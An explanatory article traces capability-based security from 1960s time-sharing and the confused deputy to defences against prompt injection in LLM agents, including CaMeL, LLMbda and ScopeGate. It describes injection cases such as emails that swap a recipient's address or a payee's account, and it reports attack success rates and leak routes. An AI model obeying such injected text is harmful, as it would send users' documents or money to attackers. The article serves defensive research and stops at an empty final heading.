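# Capability-based security for LLM agents

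## What a capability is, and the problem it was meant to solve

Capability-based security is a way of limiting what programs can do. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource, such as a file or a printer, and gives any program holding it the right to use that resource. A program without a capability to a file cannot open the file, even if it has the file's name. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out the idea in 1965 for computers that many people used at once, and published it in 1966. Designers of language-model agents have since adopted it, most prominently in Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025).

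An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools. The model reads text and chooses a tool call, such as sending an email, and ordinary software carries out the call. The model receives instructions and working material as one stream of text, and David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that the agent will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. If the model can only write a score, the harm is one undeserved interview. If it can call tools, designers should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The harm an injection can do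 therefore depends on how much power the agent has when it reads the text.

### Dennis and Van Horn's list of capabilities

The shared machines of the 1960s ran many users' programs in the same memory. Their designers had to stop one user's faulty program from overwriting another's data, while still letting people share routines and files. Dennis and Van Horn started from the *computation*, a set of processes that share one list of capabilities, which they called the C-list. A computation can use everything on its C-list and nothing else.

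Each entry contains a pointer to an object and a record of what the computation may do with it. For a segment (a named block of memory, which also served as a file) the possible rights are combinations of reading, writing and executing. A further mark shows whether the computation owns the object; an owner may delete a segment, or grant and deny it to others. The C-list of a small statistics job might look like this:

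| Index | Object | Permitted actions | Owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Segment holding the program | Execute | No |
| 2 | Segment holding survey data | Read | No |
| 3 | Segment for results | Read, write | Yes |
| 4 | Output to a terminal | Start the transfer | No |

A process uses an entry by giving its index number, for example to ask for a word from segment 2. It cannot express a request for somebody else's payroll, because no number on its list refers to the payroll. If it gives a number with no entry behind it, or tries to write through entry 2, the system suspends the process and alerts the computation that created it. Programs cannot forge entries, because the supervisor, the trusted core of the system, maintains the list, and programs can change it only through a fixed set of instructions.

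One computation can create another and fill the new computation's C-list entry by entry. The `grant` instruction copies a capability from the parent's list to the child's, and the parent can reduce the rights it passes on. For example, a parent that can read, write and execute a segment can grant only the right to execute it. It can never grant a right that its own list does not imply. Dennis and Van Horn had debugging in mind. A program under test is likely to be faulty, so the debugger should run it with access to a few objects and keep the rest of the user's files out of reach. The parent can also inspect the child's list and erase entries from it, although later critics claimed that capabilities cannot be revoked.

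Most operating systems instead attach an access-control list to each file, recording which users may access it and what each may do. When a program asks for a file by name, the system checks the list for the user on whose behalf the program is running. The two schemes can look like the same information stored in two ways, because in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, each column is an access-control list and each row is a C-list. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the belief that the schemes are equivalent the Equivalence Myth and reports, with his permission, that the security researcher David Wagner once held it.

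They answer that the table is a snapshot that omits both the rules by which its cells change and the direction of the references. In an access-control list, the references point from the file to the user, so a program needs a separate way to indicate which file it wants, normally a filename. A capability points from the program to the file, so it both identifies the file and grants access to it. Processes also start and stop too quickly for anyone to keep an access-control list of them up to date, so these lists name user accounts instead, and every program a user starts runs with that user's permissions.

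Ambient authority is power that a program has because of who runs it, and that it uses without specifying which authority it is using. Miller and colleagues give the Unix call `open()` as an example. The caller supplies a filename but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which user's process made it.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the standard account of what goes wrong with ambient authority. It is a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its engineers built the name of a statistics file, (SYSX)STAT, into the compiler. To let the compiler write to that file, they gave it a "home files license", which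 allowed a program to write any file in its own directory.

The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were also in that directory. A user found the name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested write access to the file from the operating system. The operating system found that the compiler held a license for SYSX and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

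Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and none of them works. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but people have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the code predates that directory, and some users have legitimate access to files in it. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but then someone would have to amend the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added to the directory. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody else granted the license.

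The compiler's power to write the statistics came from its license, and its power to write debugging output should have come from the user, but it had no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare tried adding a system call that let a program "switch hats" before opening a file. If the compiler had selected the user's authority, the request for (SYSX)BILL would have failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and other things besides files needed protection. Hardy's written-out rule for when a program may open a file eventually contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

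In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability to the statistics file but no general license over SYSX. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. The user in the story has no capability to the billing file, so they cannot pass one to the compiler, even if they know the name (SYSX)BILL. The attack had worked because the user supplied the file's name, the compiler supplied the authority to write to it, and the operating system combined the two. A capability both identifies a file and grants authority over it, so whoever picks the file must already have the right to use it.

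Dennis and Van Horn's design already supported this. It included protected procedures, which are service routines that run with their own C-list. A program calling one could pass it a single capability from the program's own list, to be used for that call. Ordinary Unix can do something similar. *The Confused Deputy*, a University of Texas lecture with the same title as Hardy's article, describes a small launcher that opens the debug file and passes the compiler an open file descriptor instead of a file name. A file descriptor is the number a Unix process uses to refer to a file it has already opened.

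Capabilities do not make every deputy safe. A compiler that mixed up its two capabilities could still write debugging output over the statistics, and Miller and colleagues warn that a program which tries each of its capabilities in turn until one works reintroduces the confused deputy problem. The program has to keep track of what each capability is for, which it can do because each arrives as part of a particular request. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, so it is uncertain how far Hardy's solution applies to them.

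### Miller's object-capability model

Mark Miller turned these ideas into a general model of programming. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral dissertation, begins with two Unix commands that do the same job:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

Both commands copy one file into another. The program `cp` receives two names and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file its user might name. In the second command, the shell opens the files and passes the open descriptors to `cat`, which only needs to read from one and write to the other. Unix gives both programs all of the user's permissions, although only `cat` could do the job without them.

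Under the principle of least authority, each component gets only the authority its task requires. In Miller's example, Solitaire needs some memory, a window, the user's clicks and one file for the score, but a conventional system also lets it read the user's email and delete their documents. A fixed policy written in advance is of limited help because a program's needs change as it runs. Passing a capability with each request grants the authority when it is needed.

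In the object-capability model a running system consists of objects connected by references, and an object can affect the rest of the world only by sending messages along references it holds. The references are the capabilities. Take three objects, A, B and C. B can come to hold a reference to C in only four ways:

- Initial conditions: B already held the reference at the moment the analysis begins.
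- Parenthood: B creates C, and at that moment is the only object with a reference to it.
- Endowment: A holds a reference to C and creates B with that reference built in.
- Introduction: A holds references to both B and C, and sends B a message that includes the reference to C.

The model works only if the language prevents objects from interacting except through references they have been given. C++ lets a program turn an arbitrary number into a pointer, which amounts to forging a reference. Java's writable static variables let two objects interact even though no reference connects them. Without such features, two unconnected groups of objects can never become connected, because no object can give either group a reference to the other. If a single object connects the groups, everything that passes between them depends on how that object behaves.

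Miller distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may access directly, while authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. Suppose program A may write to the password file and program B may not, but A writes into the file whatever B sends it. B then has the authority to change the file without having permission to, so an auditor who lists every program with permission to write the file will not find B.

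To judge whether an arrangement is safe one therefore has to bound authority, and Miller orders the options like this:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

EA (eventual authority) is the authority that programs will actually come to have. Nobody can compute it in general, because that would mean predicting what every program does. TA, the topology-based bound, uses only the graph of references and assumes that every object passes on everything it can. It is easy to compute and never misses a danger, but it rules out many harmless arrangements. BA, the behaviour-based bound, tightens TA by taking into account what a few small, well-understood programs do. If BA does not include object B's access to object C, B will never gain that access, and the arrangement is safe in that respect.

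Those small programs allow attenuation, which means passing on a weaker version of a capability. Miller's main example is the caretaker, a pattern David Redell described in 1974. Suppose A wants to let B use C for a while but be able to end that access. A creates two objects that share an on/off switch. One, the caretaker, forwards every message it receives to C while the switch is on. The other, the gate, can turn the switch off. A gives B the caretaker and keeps the gate. B can then use the caretaker as if it were C until A turns the switch off. A variant that forwards only certain kinds of message gives B read-only access to C.

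B can bypass the caretaker if C answers one of B's messages with a direct reference to itself. Miller's membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that passes through it, in either direction, in its own caretaker. The same gate controls all of these caretakers.

### Revocation and confinement

For twenty years, researchers made two complaints about capabilities. One was that nobody can revoke a capability after handing it over. Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that with unforgeable references "revocation is infeasible". The other was that nobody can confine capabilities, because any program that holds one can pass it to any other. In 1988, Paul Karger called this inability to confine them fundamental.

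Miller and colleagues answer the first complaint with the caretaker. They grant that the complaint is partly true, because B still holds its capability after A closes the gate, but that capability no longer leads to C. Any copies B passed on also stop working, because B could only pass on access to the caretaker. The guarantee is weaker over a network. Miller notes that B keeps its access if the connection fails before the message closing the gate arrives. The gate therefore needs a dead man's switch that closes it automatically if it receives no message from A for a set time.

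The complaint about confinement leaves out the rule of introduction, which says that A can pass C to B only if A already holds a reference to B. Never connecting a group of programs to B is therefore enough to keep them from sharing capabilities with B. Karger's dissertation, which makes the complaint, reports eight pages later that the KeyKOS operating system achieved confinement.

Earl Boebert had made the more careful case in 1984. His attack involves a high-security program that may read a low-security program's memory segment but must never write to it, since that could leak secrets. The low-security program stores its own capability for writing to the segment inside the segment. The high-security program reads the segment, picks up the capability, and can now write secrets where the low-security program will find them. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems treat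 storing data and storing capabilities as separate operations, so a designer can let data cross between the levels while blocking capabilities. They concede the point for systems in which a capability is simply a secret string of bits, because anything that can carry text can then carry authority. In the dissertation, Miller also concedes that no mechanism can stop Boebert's attack between mutually distrustful machines on an open network, because they exchange only bits. Agents whose tools run on other companies' servers are in that situation.

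The paper did not persuade everyone. The USENIX Security conference rejected it in 2003, as Miller, signing as MarkM, told a mailing list. In a message quoted by Frantz (2015) in a thread titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, Jerry Leichter praised the paper but said it "cheats a bit" by meeting complaints with extensions to the model. This criticism seems unfair to the caretaker, an ordinary program inside the model that predates the complaints it answers. It is fairer to the reply to Boebert, which relies on a separation of data from capabilities that his definition of a capability machine did not include. Gutmann (2015) objected in the same thread that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can demolish any "myth", whether or not the solutions work in practice. KeyKOS was a real system, and Hardy, whose company made it, reports that its capability systems were usually smaller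 than comparable ones built on access lists. But a vendor's report on its own product is not enough to establish how well the approach works for ordinary programmers, and when Miller wrote his dissertation, every widely used operating system still gave each program its user's full power.

### What access control does not stop

Confinement in Miller's sense is like using a pocket calculator from a manufacturer one does not trust. The buyer can see that no wires come out of the case, so the manufacturer will not receive the figures entered. In software, the seller supplies only code, and the buyer supplies every reference the running program starts with. Miller says that this covers only overt channels, which run along references.

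Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) first posed the problem in a wider form. It describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. Even if the system blocks all unauthorised access, the service can still leak what the customer gave it, and unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves no trace. The service might store the data in a file that the service's owner reads later, or encode a few bits in the amount of the bill. It might open and close a file in a pattern, while a second program receives the data bit by bit by repeatedly testing whether the file is free. It might even vary how heavily it uses the machine and let an accomplice measure the slowdown.

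Lampson sorts these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Total isolation would close all of them but make most programs useless. His workable rule is that the customer must determine everything the service feeds into its legitimate and covert channels. To hide signals in the covert channels, the system may have to slow the program down or generate unnecessary disk traffic. Lampson expects this to use a lot of computing resources and offers a less demanding alternative, which is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

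If an agent can read a mailbox and send mail, an injected sentence can get it to forward the mailbox to a stranger. This attack needs no subtle method because it uses a legitimate channel, at full speed, and both capabilities may be exactly the ones the agent's task requires.

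## How CaMeL separates the plan from untrusted data

An agent that reads a mailbox and sends mail is dangerous because one model both reads the attacker's text and chooses the next tool call. Simon Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads emails, web pages or files. The quarantined model reads them and has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The planner can then use that name to have the summary displayed to the user without reading it. If an email tells the assistant to delete everything, only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and it has no tools to carry it out.

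*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a gap that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, who built CaMeL, found in the Dual LLM pattern. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. An injection in the notes cannot add a step to this plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the agent will then send the document to the attacker. The pattern protects the control flow (which tools the agent calls and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that go into those calls).

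### One request, line by line

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison illustrates it with the request "Find Bob's email in my last email and send him a reminder". The planner turns this into a short program in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already write well. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
email = get_last_email()
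address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="Don't forget our meeting.")
```

The planner writes the whole program before any tool runs, using only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, then executes the program.

The first line fetches the email, which the interpreter stores in the variable `email` with a provenance label. The label has two parts. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *readers* records who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The CaMeL paper calls these labels "capabilities", a use of the word that Mark Miller objects to. Parts of one result can have different labels. For example, the description of a calendar event is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if somebody else did.

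The second line gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the format of an email address. The interpreter stores the answer in `address`. Since the answer was derived from the email, it inherits the email's label. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, formalise labels of this kind. If a value depends on two others, with sources S₁ and S₂ and permitted readers R₁ and R₂, its label is

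(S₁ ∪ S₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

In CaMeL, a value computed from two inputs keeps all the sources of both, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. For example, if Alice and Bob can read an email but only Alice can read a file, then only Alice can read a summary of the two.

The third line sends the reminder. The subject and body are trusted because the planner wrote them, but the address came from the email. Before making the call, the interpreter runs the policy for `send_email`. A policy is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In Willison's example, the agent may always read the last email but may send mail only to a trusted recipient. If the user's policies list Bob's address as trusted, CaMeL sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user to approve it.

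If the email contains an injection that gives the attacker's address as Bob's, the program does not change. The attacker's address ends up in `address` with the same label that Bob's real address would have had, and the policy stops the call unless the user has listed that address. CaMeL does not try to detect the attack, so rewording the injection does not help the attacker. But CaMeL also interrupts honest requests when the user has not listed Bob's real address.

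Garby and colleagues tested a similar case. A conventional agent using GPT-4o read an email with a postscript, supposedly from Bob, asking for a cancellation note instead of a reminder, and it sent the cancellation. An agent built on CaMeL's design, using GPT-5.2, sent the reminder. Because the agents used different models, this is a demonstration rather than a controlled comparison. The second agent's policy guaranteed the email's content by requiring a trusted subject and body, but it accepted an untrusted recipient, so it did not guarantee where the email would go.

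*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection of the plan "control-flow integrity", meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a program that trusted input has fixed. CaMeL provides this even without policies, although untrusted data can still determine which of the program's branches runs. Only the policies protect against a wrong value inside a correct plan.

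### What has to be trusted

CaMeL's security depends on the planner, the interpreter, the policies and the labels that tools attach to their results all working correctly, but it does not require the quarantined model to resist injections. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the output of some tools.

In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Emma Miller question CaMeL's assumption that the user's request can be trusted. An attacker might use phishing to get an employee to paste in a crafted prompt, and the planner would treat the attack as the user's request. Tallam and Miller suggest screening requests for suspicious phrases and links. That may catch careless attacks, but it brings back the kind of detection that CaMeL was designed to do without. Willison objects to detectors because an attacker will search for the 1% of attacks that a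 99% accurate filter misses.

The separation can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planner would then never see the user's email.

### Measuring security and lost work

Most tests of CaMeL use the benchmark that *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced. It has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files (40 tasks), Slack (21), travel booking (20) and banking (16). According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the malicious text sits where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email. After each run, fixed checks test the state of the simulated world, such as whether money moved. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent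 completes correctly, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

The benchmark began with 629 attacked cases. The current version pairs each task with every attack goal for its setting, which gives

40 × 14 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 949

attacked instances. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, trying each one three times. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 of 48 with them. With Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 34 and 18. Because there were so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals extend more than 20 percentage points either side of each completion rate, and the intervals with and without policies overlap. But the drop is probably real, even if its size is uncertain, because both conditions used the same tasks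 and the second model's results fell just as sharply.

With policies on, no attack succeeded against either model in any completed run. However, only a little over half of the 432 attack runs planned for GPT-5.2 finished, so the results of the rest are unknown.

Without the policies, only one of 240 completed attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 and four of 382 against MiMo-v2.5, so there were also few attacks left for the policies to stop. Garby and colleagues point out that in 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never include. For example, an injection might request a transfer when the user only wanted a summary of recent payments. The fixed plan generally defeats such attacks without any policy, so these results are better evidence for separating the two models than for CaMeL's policies.

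The benchmark is also becoming easy for new models. In a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. They warn against reading this as general immunity, because attackers who adapted to their targets in a large red-teaming competition succeeded against every frontier model tested.

Policies can block ordinary tasks, because many of them need untrusted data. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, for example, the payee's account number comes from that file, so a strict policy blocks the payment. Other systems have the same problem. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules in the programming language Haskell. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

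The fixed plan itself makes agents less successful at tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent shares among four specialists. Each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL with no policies. (CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent does not automatically extend to such a team.) The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

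Most of the failures occurred because the planner had committed to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool when a result shows that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for it. The planner also has to know the format of every tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add the formats to the tool descriptions.

Stronger models lost less utility, perhaps because their plans cover more of what could happen. Better models seem less likely to reduce the utility lost to security policies, because an address from a stranger's email is untrusted no matter how capable the planner is.

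*ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that filter or reword the model's input, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

### Two faults in the tracking

A policy is only as good as the labels it checks, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can be wrong.

One fault in CaMeL is that it can leak information through code that does not run. Suppose a program sets a variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the user's secret bank balance is below some threshold. The value of `rich` now depends on the balance, so it should be secret in either case. But CaMeL marks `rich` as secret only if it executes the line that changes it. If the balance is high, it skips that line, and `rich` stays marked as public. A later line that sends an email only if `rich` is true will then pass the policy check and reveal that the balance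 is high. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who built on CaMeL's interpreter, say their system inherits it.

The other fault is in the loop around the interpreter, which asks the planner for another attempt when its program fails. The interpreter tracks labels, but the loop is ordinary Python and does not. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it. Most systems that track information flow tolerate one leaked bit per run, but here an attacker could make the loop repeat until it had revealed the whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages that it carries from one attempt to the next, but nobody has proved that this is enough to prevent the leak.

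Neither fault lets an injected email rewrite the program. To exploit either one, an attacker would need the planner to write code with a vulnerable structure, and the planner does not read the attacker's text. But an ordinary program might have that structure by accident, and CaMeL's claim to offer guarantees is weaker if those guarantees depend on avoiding such programs by chance.

### A calculus with proofs

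Garby and colleagues address this with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value and every conversation with a model carries a label, and each step of a program updates these labels by fixed rules. If code that depends on a secret tries to write to a public conversation, the program stops instead of just skipping the write, because a skipped write could also leak information.

The main theorem about LLMbda is a form of noninterference, which means that if the inputs to two runs differ only in untrusted data, everything labelled trusted comes out the same in both. The same definition works for secrets, so two runs that differ only in secret data have the same public results. Because language model output is partly random, "the same" here means "with the same probabilities".

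The theorem makes one exception, which is that untrusted or secret data may affect whether a program finishes. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the visible results in the two runs, and let d(μ) and d(ν) be the probabilities that each run never finishes. Then

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (d(μ) + d(ν))

where the left-hand sum covers every visible result q. If each run fails to finish 2% of the time, the left side is at most 0.02. If both always finish, the probabilities are identical. The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, software that verifies each step of a proof mechanically, and the interpreter that runs the agents is itself written in Lean.

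Strict noninterference would rule out paying a bill described in a file, so LLMbda has an explicit exception called endorsement. The instruction `endorse` marks an untrusted value as trusted. The instruction appears in the program, where a reviewer can find it, and it cannot make a secret public. It has no effect if the program ran it only because of untrusted data.

Some endorsements carry little risk. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of eight categories and the program endorses the category, an attacker can influence at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An account number has no such limit, and Garby and colleagues say that trusting one rests on the user's decision to have the agent pay whatever bill is in the file.

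Their agent, Randori, takes its name from free sparring in martial arts. Its planner practises on mock data until its program works, and then writes a final version for the real account. Failed practice attempts cannot reveal real secrets or pass on an injection, so the retry loop can run safely inside the language. The planner decides what to endorse before the agent reads any real data. These are the banking results without attacks, out of 48 runs:

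| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policies | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, with policies | 18 | 18 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Not reported | 26 |
| Randori, with endorsement | 36 | 31 |

Attacks on Randori also failed in all but two of 1,296 runs across three models. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed twice as many runs as CaMeL with policies, but the comparison is uneven because Garby and colleagues deliberately gave Randori's tools looser policies. The MiMo-v2.5 results suggest that the looser policies matter. Randori completed 13 more runs than CaMeL with policies, and eight of those 13 remained when the researchers disabled endorsement. The proofs show that Randori enforces its policies correctly, but not that an agent could complete 36 runs under a correct version of CaMeL's stricter policies.

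### Writing policies and approving exceptions

According to Willison, the CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must specify and maintain these policies, and that frequent requests for approval wear people down until they approve everything. Willison, who still struggles with Amazon's system for access permissions after two decades in application security, is "deeply nervous" about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

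In CaMeL, each tool has its own policy function. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits as a whole. They recommend a shared policy language with reusable rules, and three levels of control. The agent could read public data after a basic check. It would ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change something in the user's own files. Sending email or money would require the full policy check and multi-factor approval. This should reduce interruptions, but Tallam and Miller did not test the scheme on CaMeL.

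An approval prompt and an endorsement both allow an untrusted value to be used, but at different times. The prompt shows the actual address or account number, so a user who still reads the prompts can notice a wrong payee. Randori's planner endorses a value before anyone knows what it will be, which avoids interrupting the user but gives them no chance to notice the error.

Policies can also fail late. CaMeL checks a call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do an hour's work before a policy blocks the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a diagram of every path the agent could take, marks which values are untrusted, and gives the result to a model checker, a tool that searches all the paths for violations. One rule reads:

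AG(`update_password` is called ⇒ the new password is trusted)

"AG" means at every step of every path. If the rule can fail, the model checker returns a path on which it fails, and the planner uses that path to repair the program. CaMeLoT can also express duties that CaMeL's call-by-call policies cannot, such as a rule that an agent must eventually resolve or escalate every security incident it opens.

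CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that are unknown until the program runs, such as who can read a shared file. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the two systems on all 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the program did not do what the user wanted under either system. In the other 75, the systems agreed 59 times, allowing 42 programs and blocking 17. The experiment contained no injections, so all 17 blocked programs were for ordinary requests. Checking a program early avoids wasted work, but users would still need looser policies or an approval step to complete those tasks.

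## Labels on data compared with references that confer authority

In *Capabilities and prompt injection*, Karp (2025) sent a description of CaMeL to the cap-talk mailing list. Mark Miller replied that its tags "don't even sound vaguely like ocaps". "Ocap" is short for object-capability, a term Miller coined because people had used "capability" so loosely that it no longer meant anything. CaMeL's tags sounded to him like taint tracking, in which software marks data from a suspect source and copies the mark onto everything computed from that data.

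Miller thought taint tracking could be "very valuable" against prompt injection but doubted that it gives a hard guarantee. He was not criticising the CaMeL paper. Taint tracking works well if the model only writes exploitable code by accident. But a fallible programmer might write anything a malicious one might, even if the probability is tiny. Catching every such program takes a sound information-flow checker, which also rejects many correct programs unless the programmer (human or model) has learned to write code that passes.

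Miller's comment was a "brief cursory reaction" to a two-sentence summary, but Garby and colleagues later found a fault of the kind it described in CaMeL, a leak through skipped code. Taint tracking can still guarantee some properties. Costa, Köpf and colleagues use a formal model of agent planners to work out which ones in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

### One payment, controlled in two ways

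Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice that arrived by email. In a system with labels, the account number has a label recording that it came from the email, but the label doesn't restrict payments by itself. The agent's software can still pay anybody, so if the payment tool's policy ignores the label, the money goes to whatever account the email lists.

In a capability system, the user could instead give the agent an object that makes one payment of up to £200 to the plumber's account. An agent with only this object cannot pay anyone else, and the system needs no policy based on where the invoice came from.

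The object does not control what happens to information, though. If the agent can also read the user's files and send mail, those capabilities do not stop it from copying a file into a message. A label would follow the file's contents into the message, where a policy could catch it. *ToolFence* draws the same distinction. Unlike CaMeL's tags, its capabilities are units of authorisation that specify a tool, an effect, the permitted arguments and a budget.

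### A holder that an attacker can persuade

Capabilities solved the problem in Hardy's compiler because the user who chose the output file also had to supply the authority to write to it, and because the compiler's code fixed what each capability was for. An agent with real capabilities may still be open to injection if either condition doesn't hold.

Neither condition holds for an agent reading email. An attacker who writes to the user supplies no capability and does not need to, because the user has already given the agent access to the mailbox and the power to send. The code also does not specify in advance what each capability is for. The model determines that as it runs, based on everything in its context, including the attacker's email.

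In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in their system, in which a model writes code that can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program. This restricts what an injection can reach, but an attacker who steers the model into misusing a capability that the task needs "is not blocked". They ran AgentDojo's attacks on agents that had only the capabilities each task required. Eight of 1,898 attacks succeeded, seven against Gemini 2.5 Pro and one against o4-mini. They don't report results for the same models without this defense, so it is unclear how many attacks the restrictions stopped.

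Hardy wrote about compilers, and Zhao and colleagues about one system. Applying Miller's bounds on authority to language models, which Miller's dissertation did not do, leads to a more general conclusion. The tighter, behaviour-based bound requires knowing what a program will do with its references, and nobody can yet determine that from a language model's weights. The capabilities a model holds determine which effects are possible, but not which of them it will produce. A cautious designer therefore has to use the looser bound and assume that the model may use everything it holds, in any combination, for whoever wrote the text it is reading.

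One response is to give the agent only the single-payment object. Even an agent that an attacker has persuaded can then pay only the plumber. Such a narrow capability, where available, seems better than any check on the agent's choices, because it leaves the attacker almost nothing to misuse. But somebody has to know the right account before the agent reads untrusted text. In one of *ToolFence*'s examples, the user asks the agent to pay whoever a particular bill names, so nobody can create the narrow capability until something has read the bill. *ToolFence* requires the recipient to come from the bill's file, which blocks payment to a different account number planted in a message. A forged bill would still pass this check, because the user chose to trust the file.

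CaMeL lets only a model without tools read the attacker's text, which is close to confinement in Miller's sense. CaMeL therefore applies something like the object-capability discipline in its division between models, but not in the tags it calls capabilities.

### Checking the arguments of each call

Common toolkits for building agents leave this problem to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit to see what happens after a model proposes a tool call. All three control which tools the agent can see, but by default none checks whether the argument values are authorised. LlamaIndex looks up the tool by name and passes it whatever arguments the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit restricts the permitted actions and the scope of the payment key, but within those limits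 it forwards the model's choice of customer and amount. Developers can add an approval step.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed it against a mock payment system. No model was involved, so this shows only what the toolkit does once a model has been fooled. In a companion test of how often models are fooled, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call in 60.3% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

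Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call between the model and the tool. It requires the tool to be on a list, sensitive arguments to have approved values, and any payment to be below a ceiling. If repeating a call would do harm, it also requires a key that prevents the same payment from going through twice. It refuses any call that doesn't meet these requirements. An early version let through a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), because a test for whether NaN exceeds a ceiling comes out false. The repaired version blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal.

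ScopeGate works more like an access-control list than a capability system, because the software behind it keeps its full power to pay. It also depends on someone writing the list of approved accounts. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of this policy may come from a model, even indirectly, because an injection that corrupts the call could corrupt the policy too. *ToolFence* instead has an isolated model write the policy from the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, and another model can approve a missing permission while the agent is running. With Qwen3-max, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0% and lowered utility on tasks without attacks by 2.0 percentage points. The isolation addresses much of Mellafe Zuvic's objection for the initial policy, but less of it for the later approvals, because an injection may have shaped the action under review.

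### Tokens for a single action

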